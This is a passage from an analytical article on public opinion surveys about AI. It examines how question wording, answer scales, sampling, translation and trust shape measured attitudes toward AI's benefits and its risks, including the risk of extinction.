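| AI's impact on the country will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
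| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users expect much more good from AI than non-users do, but they are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Their better overall opinion of AI seems to come mostly from expecting more benefits, and most still want more regulation.

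### How people combine benefits and risks

A German survey put numbers on the way hopes and fears add up. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving our health to destroying humanity. Each of 1,100 people rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100% to +100%, averaged them for each statement (about 230 people rated each one), and fitted an equation to the 71 averages:

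value = 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit

The last term is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving it aside, a statement that people rate 10 points riskier scores 4.9 points lower in overall value, and one that they rate 10 points more beneficial scores 6.7 points higher. For AI that carries out medical diagnoses, the average risk was 20.9% and the average benefit 32.3%. The full equation predicts a value of 13.6%, and the actual average was 16.0%. (The paper's abstract gives the coefficients as −0.504 and +0.710, probably from a version without the last term.)

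Dividing the risk coefficient by the benefit coefficient gives a b of 0.73 for the average German respondent on these scales, so about 7 extra points of benefit make up for 10 extra points of risk. Respondents gave benefit more weight than risk, but they judged the statements negatively on average (−19.7%), because they saw a lot of risk (34.7%) and rated the benefit slightly below neutral (−5.2%).

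The coefficient b doesn't measure what chance of catastrophe Germans would accept, because a point on a rating scale is not a probability or a number of deaths. Respondents gave AI destroying humanity a risk rating of 42.3%, well below the 64.6% for AI administering justice, although they thought AI administering justice was even less likely to happen. Multiplying likelihood by harm would reverse that order. The statements' average likelihood also had almost no relation to their average value. The equation accounts for 96.5% of the differences in value between statements, but this close fit may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires, since someone who has just rated a prospect useless is unlikely to then rate it positive.

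In the same study, older Germans saw more risk and less benefit, but age and sex together explained only about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. Differences in how ready people felt to use technology and AI could explain women's slightly lower overall ratings. The researchers also measured willingness to take risks but left it out of their final models, apparently because it predicted little. This conflicts with Jones's finding, but the countries and questions differed. Jones asked about support for developing AI, which may depend more on a person's appetite for risk than ratings of 15 separate prospects do.

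### Trust without reassurance

Arguments for building public trust in AI often assume that trust makes people see less risk, which makes them more accepting. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) tests this with a Chinese survey. Interviewers visited households in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025 and obtained 10,294 valid responses. The main analysis excludes people who answered "do not know" to key questions. This leaves 6,617 people and removes more than a third of the sample, probably including many who knew least about AI. The paper measures acceptance by how acceptable people found 11 applications, such as household robots, self-driving cars and virtual companions.

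The researchers distinguished four kinds of trust in automated technology. The table shows how much perceived benefits and risks changed with each kind, with the other kinds and people's understanding of AI held constant.

| Kind of trust | Perceived benefits | Perceived risks |
|---|---|---|
| General readiness to trust it | +0.023 | +0.066 |
| Belief that it is competent | +0.134 | No reliable effect |
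| Belief that it means well | +0.028 | −0.198 |
| Belief that it keeps to principles such as honesty | +0.156 | No reliable effect |

All four kinds of trust were associated with higher perceived benefits, but only the belief that AI means well was associated with lower perceived risks. General readiness to trust was associated with higher perceived risks. Perceived benefits were the strongest predictor of acceptance (+0.300). Perceived risks had a small positive coefficient (+0.055), so people who saw more risk were, if anything, slightly more accepting.

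The belief that AI means well reassured people more than any other belief in the survey, but it did almost nothing for acceptance by changing how they saw benefits and risks. Its effect through benefits was 0.028 × 0.300 = +0.008, and its effect through lower perceived risks was −0.198 × 0.055 = −0.011, so the two roughly cancelled out. Only a small direct link to acceptance (+0.024) remained. Belief in AI's competence did not reassure people, but it was tied to more acceptance because competent systems seemed more useful.

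The positive coefficient for risk doesn't show that danger attracts people, because those who have thought more about AI may notice both more benefits and more risks, and some respondents may tend to agree with any statement. The paper also suggests that people who see strong government oversight may regard risk as a normal part of innovation. Reassurance might work better in Germany, where people who saw more risk clearly valued AI less. The Chinese questions were about accepting household robots, so they don't show how trust would affect people's willingness to accept a stated chance of catastrophe.

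### Does using AI change people's minds?

Heavy use may make people like AI, or people who already like AI may use it more. In a group of 100 people, half might like AI and nobody might ever change their mind. If 40 of those who like it and 10 of the others became heavy users, 80% of heavy users would like AI, compared with 20% of everyone else. A single survey would find the same figures if heavy use had caused the whole difference.

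A single survey can rule out some explanations for a difference between heavy and light users of AI. If the difference remains when researchers compare people of the same age, sex and education, those traits did not cause it. But researchers cannot adjust for traits they did not measure, such as general optimism. Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that concern about AI was linked to experience with ChatGPT, trust in science, and the belief that developers should be cautious with new technology. Any of these could affect concern about AI, and concern could also affect whether someone tries ChatGPT.

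Americans' use of AI and their worry about it have risen together, as the Fox News poll showed, and other surveys fit that pattern. According to NORC, the share of men using AI in their personal lives rose from 55% to 67% between April and November 2025, and the share of women rose from 43% to 58%. Jones finds that Americans' support for developing AI began to decline almost exactly at the start of that period. If using AI does make people more favourable to it, the effect was too weak to outweigh whatever else was changing their minds.

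Surveys that question the same people repeatedly are more useful because they show what changed first. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose, while their average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. They seem to have grown used to AI without becoming fonder of it, although their negative attitudes weakened slightly more than their positive ones. The sample is small, and the study had no comparison group whose dependence stayed the same.

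Annenberg's panel is much larger, with 1,241 people who answered in both rounds. Their average expectation of AI's impact barely changed in four months, but individuals' answers did. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that they kept the same positions relative to each other. Some of the change is probably random error, which would also make differences between groups harder to see in any single survey. Annenberg's tables do not include separate results for people who started or stopped using AI between the two rounds. Comparing those people would come closest to answering the question.

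What people hear about AI can change their estimate of its risks, at least for a few hours. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience's answers before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the danger AI poses to humanity. The median estimate of that danger, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Little else could have changed their minds in one evening, but the study had no comparison group, and its participants had chosen to attend an event on this danger and began with a very high estimate. The result may still help explain why awareness has such mixed effects across Pew's countries, since someone who has "heard a lot" about AI may have heard mostly about its uses or mostly about its dangers.

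## How wording changes the answers

A pollster can shift a result without anyone changing their mind, by adding a middle answer, setting a deadline or naming a danger that respondents had not thought of. Researchers can estimate the size of these shifts by comparing two versions of a question from one pollster, or questions that several pollsters asked the same population within a few months. Comparisons between pollsters are less exact because their samples differ as well as their wording.

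### Room in the middle

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys for Our World in Data, a website of research and statistics on global problems. Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, Annenberg and Ipsos ran the surveys between March and October 2026, all with probability samples. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked whether AI does more harm or more good. In Gallup's survey, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good, so about half took neither side. In Quinnipiac's, 55% said more harm, 34% said more good, and 11% took neither side.

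If the two samples held similar views, about 41% of Americans are torn or have no firm opinion, but pick a side when a poll makes it hard not to. Of those 41 points, 16 went to harm and 25 to good, so the people in the middle leaned towards the benefits. In response to Pew's question, 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% gave a mainly positive view.

Australians who favoured a balanced approach to regulating AI leaned towards caution when asked to pick a side. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports on an online poll of 2,010 Australians, which the polling company Talbot Mills Research ran in January 2026. Respondents could choose strict rules even if these slow innovation, minimal rules that mostly leave matters to the market, or a balanced approach that protects people but still allows innovation. The pollster then asked those who chose balance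 which way they leaned, "even if only slightly".

| Preferred approach | First answer | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 36% | 69% |
| Balanced approach | 53% | – |
| Minimal rules | 5% | 22% |
| Unsure | 5% | 9% |

About six in ten of the balanced group leaned towards strict rules and about three in ten towards minimal ones. The campaign accurately presents the 69% as the share who favour strict rules when forced to choose, but nearly half of them had first preferred something else and may favour strict rules only slightly. The 36% who chose strict rules when balance was an option probably understates support, because the balanced option promised both safety and innovation, so people did not have to give up either. Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026) reports that support for strict rules rose by 8 points from August 2025 when people could choose balance,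 but by only 5 points when they could not.

Offering an "unsure" answer can have a similar effect. In the January survey, 46% of Australians said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, 33% said the reverse and 21% were unsure. (The campaign's summary says that "most" see greater risks, but 46% is not a majority.) Two months later the Lowy Institute offered only two answers, and 64% chose the risks and 34% the benefits. The share choosing the benefits was almost the same, so almost everyone who was unsure in January might have chosen the risks if pressed. Different samples may explain some of the change, but the pattern fits the answers about regulation.

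Some people choose a neutral answer to avoid thinking a question through. Survey researchers call this satisficing, and *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites 2002 work by Krosnick and colleagues on how a neutral option encourages it. Other people are sincerely divided, like the participants in Gallup's test interviews who felt both hope and worry. A survey without a neutral option counts both groups as supporters or opponents. Asking neutral respondents a follow-up question about which way they lean is better, because it records both their neutral answer and their lean.

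### For you or for society

Gallup's global survey found that people tend to expect more good from AI for themselves than for their country. In Australia the difference is small. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 65% said AI creates more problems than it solves overall, and 61% said it does so for them personally. The overall question had 3,543 answers and the personal one had 1,413, so the margin of error on the 4-point gap is about 3 points, and the gap is only slightly larger than chance would normally produce. Among age groups, the gap was widest for people aged 35 to 49, at 7 points, and it reached 9 points in South Australia and Tasmania. The company's chief executive gave the personal figure as 69% in the same release, apparently by mistake. Talbot Mills found a 3-point gap, with 51% calling AI positive for them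 personally and 48% calling it positive for society.

The answers seem to have depended more on whether the question mentioned problems than on whether it asked about respondents themselves or society. In Roy Morgan's survey, 39% said that AI solves more problems than it creates for them, while 51% in the Talbot Mills survey called it positive for them, even though they could also answer "unsure". Someone who has to check a chatbot's work for errors may think that it creates problems and still be glad to have it. Roy Morgan surveyed people by text message and Talbot Mills used an online sample, which may explain part of the 12-point difference.

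### Words, percentages and odds

Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, surveyed Americans about AI twice in the spring of 2023 and changed the answer scale in between. In April, 2,444 adults rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, using phrases such as "not at all likely" and "moderately likely". The think tank estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely", which 66% chose, though that figure is probably for the ten-year question.

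In June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that only 13% would answer exactly zero. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. The later deadline explains some of the difference from the question about the next ten years. The answer scale probably explains much of the rest, because someone who puts the chance at 1% can honestly call it "not at all likely" and is then counted in a group that seems to see no danger.

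The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. If ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 83%, the median is 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, and the mean is 260 / 10 = 26%. If the person who said 83% had said 100%, the mean would rise to 27.7% and the median would stay the same. "The average American sees a 26% risk of extinction" and "half of Americans put the risk at 15% or less" are both fair descriptions of the June results, so a campaigner could choose the first and a sceptic the second. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution.

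Experts' answers are skewed in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In that survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant answered one of three slightly different questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. One was about future AI advances in general, one added a limit of 100 years, and one was about humans being unable to control advanced AI. In the 2022 round, the median was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered each version, and many people pick either 5% or 10%, so a small difference between the groups could have produced this odd result.

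The largest known effect of an answer scale comes from a survey that the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran alongside it. They asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of various disasters by 2100, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, they asked for answers in the form "1 in X", after showing people ten examples such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower and about the same as the risk of dying on a single commercial flight.

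The organisers changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much of this came from the odds format and how much from the examples, several of which were extremely unlikely events. Both may have made it easier to give a tiny number. When asked for a percentage, people who mean "possible, but very unlikely" tend to write 1 or 2, because few think in decimals. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people reading about a risk generally see "1 in 20" as more dangerous than "5%". This fits the follow-up survey, because if "1 in 1,000" sounds worse than "0.1%", people need a larger X to express the same slight worry.

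Such effects matter for questions about acceptable risk. When University of Queensland researchers asked Australians whether they would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, a respondent who already put the danger at 2% would have seen a reduction, while one who put it at 1 in 30 million would have seen a 300,000-fold increase. Yet the same person might give either estimate, depending on the answer scale. Writing the risk as "1 in 100" would probably have made it sound more dangerous and led more people to refuse.

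### Naming the danger

Few people name AI when a pollster asks what might end humanity without offering a list of answers. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov showed Britons a list of threats in 2023 and let them pick up to three, 17% picked AI.

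Listing AI as an option seems to have nearly doubled its share, while the shares for climate change and pandemics fell to 38% and 29%. People picked only about two threats from YouGov's list but usually wrote down three of their own, so most shares should have been lower with the list. The 8-point rise in AI's share therefore probably understates the effect of listing it. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly until they see it listed.

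The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tracks public awareness of such dangers, has asked Americans a similar open question since 2022. In its early studies, 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI among the three most likely causes. The American share was 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each survey had about 300 Prolific participants, so the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the 10-point rise in 2026 is larger than its margin of error of about 7 points. The organisation says that the 34% is not very meaningful alone, and that some participants did not take the questions seriously.

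Asking people to name three causes of human extinction also doesn't capture every risk they are aware of or show how likely they think each one is. A person may think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still leave it out because nuclear war, climate change and pandemics seem more likely. Someone else may name AI because nothing else comes to mind, even if they think extinction of any kind is nearly impossible.

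Several pollsters questioned Americans around April 2023, which makes it possible to compare wordings when the news was much the same for everyone.

| Question about AI and human extinction | Answer counted | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one of several threats is the likeliest cause? | AI | 4% | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is it within 10 years? | Moderately likely or more | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
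| Which three events could cause it within 100 years? (open question) | AI named | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| How likely is it within 50 years? | Moderately likely or more | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is it? (no deadline) | Somewhat or very likely | 44% | YouGov |
| How concerned are you about it? | Somewhat or very concerned | 46% | YouGov |

The shares are lowest where people weighed AI against other dangers or where the deadline was close, and highest where the pollster asked about AI alone and set no deadline. The 46% comes from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults (2023), so its sampling error is very small. But Rethink Priorities points out that people may have used "concerned" to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they worry about it a lot. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their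 daily lives, 72% said little or not at all.

Naming a cause of human extinction can make people more concerned about that cause than about extinction in general. YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race before it mentioned any cause. Concern about extinction from AI was higher, although AI is only one way humanity could end. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A specific story is easier to imagine, so it seems more likely than the broader event that includes it. The word "AI" may matter less than the mention of human extinction. When YouGov later asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned, which is within the range of results from its question about AI.

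AI researchers are also less likely to mention extinction unprompted than to estimate its probability when asked. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few of the more than 4,000 researchers surveyed mentioned extinction when asked an open question about what worries them most. This is consistent with the median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

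Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The "don't care" in the title is too strong, because people can care about a danger and still rank prices and health care above it. But the result does suggest that many people who call extinction likely don't mean it in the way they would if they called rain likely.

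### Agreeing with a ready-made statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. Pollsters and academics have since shown the same sentence to very different groups, which makes it a good test of how much audience and date affect answers when the wording stays the same.

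| Who answered | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,407 American adults | June 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard event on AI risk, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people, after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

Before the talk, agreement was already 53 percentage points higher among the event's self-selected audience than among Harvard's undergraduates. The talk added only 3 points, or about three people.

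Small changes of wording had much weaker effects. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked the same people whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 58% supported it, while 26% disagreed and 22% opposed it. More people were neutral about supporting it (18%) than about agreeing with it (12%). Neutral answers could also explain why agreement seems to have risen by 11 points by July. Among those who took a side in June, 69% agreed, almost the same as the 70% of voters who agreed in July, so a July question with less room for neutrality would be enough to produce the difference.

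The date of a survey also affects the answers. When YouGov repeatedly asked the same question about concern that AI will end the human race, 46% were concerned in April 2023, 43% in November 2023 and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported that concern was rising again in 2025. The 10-point fall is larger than many of the differences that wording produces. It might explain some of the students' low agreement in 2024, when concern was near its lowest, but it cannot explain a gap of 53 points.

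Polls with similar wording can still get different answers because they use different samples or are taken at different times. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. It found 55% in favour and 41% against. In April, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% against. AI was in the news a great deal between the two polls, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point difference in support came from the date and how much from the sample.

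Some people agree with almost any statement, which can inflate agreement in polls that use statements instead of direct questions. Suppose 60% of a population believe AI creates more problems than it solves, and one person in ten agrees with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The poll would find 64% agreeing (0.9 × 60 + 10). If the pollster reversed the statement, 46% would agree that AI solves more problems than it creates (0.9 × 40 + 10), leaving 54% on the negative side. Averaging the two versions gives 59%, close to the truth. Roy Morgan did this by giving half of its sample the reversed statement. Nobody reversed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the agreement figures may be a few points too high.

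People may agree with survey statements that fit together oddly because they judge each one separately and find it reasonable. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo in October 2025, most people thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, yet 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, Android Central reports. At least a tenth of the sample must have said both. The two beliefs are compatible, because an AI less intelligent than a person could still launch weapons, but it seems more plausible that many people considered the statements separately.

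Pollsters can also give a statement authority by mentioning who supports it. In spring 2023, after technology leaders published an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, YouGov tested three descriptions of the letter, one of which mentioned that it had more than 1,000 signatories. Support for a pause was between 58% and 61% under all three. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" leaders had signed, included the view of leaders who disagreed, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. More people supported a pause than opposed it under every description, but support varied by up to 10 points.

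### The dangers that move people to act

Campaigners want to know which danger would persuade people to act, which is different from whether people believe in it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times.

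A message scores well if people pick it as the best more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed closely by those about children, which did well however the researchers phrased them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Older people responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children.

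A single message could change a theme's score a lot. One message, about a chatbot that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average. Without it, people picked that theme as the best about as often as the worst. Each theme had only three messages, so the existential risk score also depends on how well the researchers wrote those three. People compared messages with each other, so some theme had to come last. Warnings of extinction motivated people less than warnings about jobs did, but they may still have motivated people.

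Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. Their experiment did not test these explanations, but its results fit the last one best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction, perhaps because most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. A simpler possible explanation is that people think a petition can protect jobs but can't do much about extinction.

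The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks, so they had no obvious reason to play down extinction. The test took place almost a year before September 2026, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The ranking may have changed since. It also matters for trade-off questions, because accepting a risk of lost jobs is very different from accepting a risk that everyone dies, and a pollster could describe AI's risk either way.

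### Answers that survive rewording

In all five surveys of Americans in 2026 that Roser compared, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, whether the question was about feelings, harm and good, or AI's effect on society. The ratio of negative to positive views ranged from less than two to one in Quinnipiac's survey to more than five to one in Pew's. Strong views were also mostly negative in the Ipsos survey, where 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

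In 2023, surveys disagreed about whether more Americans expected good or harm from AI. In January, Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves and found that 9% expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good and 46% equal amounts. In April, Rethink Priorities offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm, and found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth's description may have frightened respondents, and Rethink Priorities recruited from Prolific, whose members may like technology more than other Americans do. The type of question still matters in 2026. When Jones asked Prolific's members whether they supported further development of AI, the average answer up to May still leaned towards support.

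Whether a majority says AI's risks are greater than its benefits depends on the answers people can choose from. In Roser's surveys, the share ranged from 39% when the middle group was large to 55% when it was small. In Australia in early 2026, it was 46% or 64%, depending mainly on whether people could say they were unsure. Surveys of the same population at about the same time can therefore differ on whether this is the majority view.

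The share of people who worry about extinction from AI also depends on the question. In 2026, 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI likely, 33% of adults saw a high risk of it, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but about half of them were only "somewhat" concerned, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something very improbable. The 27% also dates from before September's alarming news and the other three figures from that month or later, so part of the difference may be a real change of opinion. Pollsters can separate such a change from the effect of wording only by repeating the same question in the same words, as YouGov and the Existential Risk Observatory have done.

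## Who is asked, and whether the question means the same everywhere

Comparing countries adds problems that a survey of one country does not have. Pollsters reach a different part of each population, translators produce different versions of the questionnaire, people in different places use answer scales differently, and someone has to combine the results. Any of these can create differences between countries that have nothing to do with opinions about AI.

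### Reaching people

For its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13, including France, Japan and South Korea, and face to face in ten, including Brazil, India and Kenya. In Australia and the United States, it used randomly recruited panels. According to Poushter and colleagues, Pew recruits the American panel by writing to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and the adult in each household with the next birthday takes part. Nearly every American adult could therefore be selected.

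Few of the people Pew selects answer the survey. About 11% respond to the recruitment survey, and 73% of those agree to join the panel. By June 2025, 34% of the people who had joined were still active, and 88% of the members Pew then contacted completed the survey. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of between 2% and 3%. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use, past voting and other traits, but this works only if the people who answer think like people with the same traits who don't. Pew warns that "question wording and practical difficulties in conducting surveys can introduce error or bias".

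Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of its 37 countries, with margins of error between 2.2 and 4.9 points, according to Cave. A simple random sample with a margin of 4.9 points would need only

0.25 × (1.96 / 0.049)² = 400 people

so in the least precise country, 1,000 interviews may tell Gallup no more than 400 independent ones would. Weighting is one likely reason. Another is that interviewers often save travel by questioning several people in the same village or neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to think alike.

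Online polls draw on people who already use the internet. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025. In the United States it used a randomly recruited panel. Elsewhere it used its own online panels, its partners' panels and "river sampling", inviting people to a survey while they are browsing. Ipsos states that such a sample "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense" and that margins of error do not apply to it. It instead gives a "credibility interval" of 3.8 points for each country, or 5.3 after an adjustment for weighting. Neither interval accounts for the views of people who are offline.

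### Online samples in countries that are partly offline

In 2025, Pew and Ipsos both asked people how familiar they were with AI, about half a year apart. Pew asked how much people had heard or read about AI, and Ipsos asked how much they knew about AI tools.

| Country | Pew: heard nothing at all | Ipsos: know nothing at all | Ipsos: used an AI tool in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 35% | 6% | 86% |
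| Nigeria | 32% | 5% | 88% |
| Brazil | 30% | 11% | 71% |
| Japan | 11% | 21% | 46% |
| France | 8% | 27% | 58% |
| United States | 5% | 18% | 54% |

Anyone who has heard nothing about AI also knows nothing about it, so the share who know nothing, which Ipsos measured, should be larger in every country than the share who have heard nothing. It is larger in Japan, France and the United States but far smaller in India, Nigeria and Brazil. AI is unlikely to have become that familiar in the six months between the surveys, so the online samples in those three countries must have missed most of the people who had never heard of it. Online panels in countries with low internet access reach mainly urban, educated and connected people, as the University of Melbourne's researchers acknowledged about their Nigerian sample.

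This makes such countries look more favourable to AI than they are, since Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about it. In Brazil, for example, 61% leaned towards excitement when Ipsos asked people to choose between excitement and concern. In Pew's survey, which also offered "both equally" as an answer, 10% were mainly excited, 37% felt both equally and 5% did not answer. Even if everyone in the last two groups had leaned towards excitement, the total would have been only 52%. So the different answer options can't explain the whole gap, and the different samples probably explain much of the rest.

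Online samples miss offline people in richer countries too, though fewer people there are offline. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos online survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. It acknowledges "the undercoverage of less internet-affine populations", and the survey set no age quotas above 75. The survey also excluded 1,629 people who rushed, gave the same answer to every item in a grid, or failed attention checks. Pew removed three people from its American survey of 5,023 for careless answering.

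### People without an opinion

When Pew asked in 2026 how AI would affect jobs, at least a fifth of adults in many countries were unsure, as were around four in ten or more in some middle-income countries.

Pollsters can make a result look more decisive by leaving out undecided respondents. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know. Dropping the undecided changes the result to 61% against 39%, which widens the lead from 17 points to 22 and assumes that they would split as everyone else did. The American lead is safe either way, because almost nine in ten of the undecided would have to choose continuing to erase it. In a hypothetical country where 36% want a pause, 24% want to continue and 40% are unsure, dropping the undecided would give almost the same result, 60% against 40%, but the lead would vanish if 65% of the undecided chose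 to continue.

Leaving out people who give no answer can also change a country's rank. In Pew's 2025 survey, 16% of Indians were mainly excited about AI, the median across the 25 countries, but 26% gave no answer. Among those who did answer, 22% were mainly excited, the same share as in South Korea.

Pew also has the opposite problem, because many people give an opinion on something they have never heard of. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10% did not say how its growing use made them feel. So at least 39% of Kenyan adults must have reacted to little more than the interviewer's description of AI, which mentioned recognising speech and pictures. Gallup avoids this by asking its attitude questions only of people who have heard of AI, but this leaves out 88% of adults in Malawi and 43% in Ecuador, according to ABC Color.

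Respondents can also skip questions about AI's benefits more often than questions about its risks. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, 781 of the 1,000 French respondents rated all four statements about risks, but only 637 rated all four about benefits. British, German and Italian respondents showed the same pattern. The average benefit score therefore comes from a smaller group than the average risk score, probably people with firmer views of AI. For their main analysis, Jungherr and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in the missing ratings. This is better than dropping people, but it assumes that those who skip a question resemble those who answer it.

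### One question in several languages

Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in German. Ipsos translated it into English, then translated the English text into the other languages, and linguists not involved in the translation reviewed the result. But two of the four statements about AI's risks came out milder in English than in German. German respondents read that AI "will" destroy many jobs and that uncontrolled development "will" be an existential threat to humanity. British respondents read that AI "is likely to" cause job losses and that unchecked development "could" pose existential threats. The French version is as mild as the English one. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

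| Statement about AI | German wording compared with English and French | Germany | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses and unemployment | Stronger | 4.49 | 5.36 | 5.47 |
| Existential threat to humanity | Stronger | 5.03 | 5.60 | 5.65 |
| Losing control over our lives | Same | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.31 |
| Parties manipulating voters | Same | 5.11 | 5.28 | 5.33 |

British and French respondents agreed about a quarter of a point more than Germans on the statements whose wording matched, and 0.7 to 0.8 points more on the two whose German wording was stronger. A stronger claim is harder to agree with, so translation may account for about half a point on those two statements. Another possible explanation is that Germans worry less about jobs, and four statements are too few to rule that out. The average across all four was 4.91 in Germany and 5.39 in the UK, and reading that gap as a national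 difference in perceived risk could overstate the difference by a factor of two.

Even when a question is translated faithfully, people in different countries may picture different things. In test interviews, Gallup found that defining AI abstractly, as something that lets computers do what usually requires human thinking, confused participants more than it helped. Lau and Nugroho explain that the final version names AI tools familiar in each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries hear different examples. Gallup says it will check whether the definition produces comparable answers.

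### Habits of answering

Some differences between countries come from how people use a scale. Ipsos asked respondents how concerning they found it that AI could reinforce biases in medical and other data, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). In Japan, 50% chose 5 or 6, and 7% chose 1 or 10. In Nigeria, 22% chose 5 or 6, and 30% chose 1 or 10. Nigerians may have stronger views on this subject, or Japanese respondents may avoid extreme answers in general. Counting only people who were "extremely concerned" gives 19% in Nigeria and 5% in Japan, although the averages (6.23 and 5.67) are fairly close.

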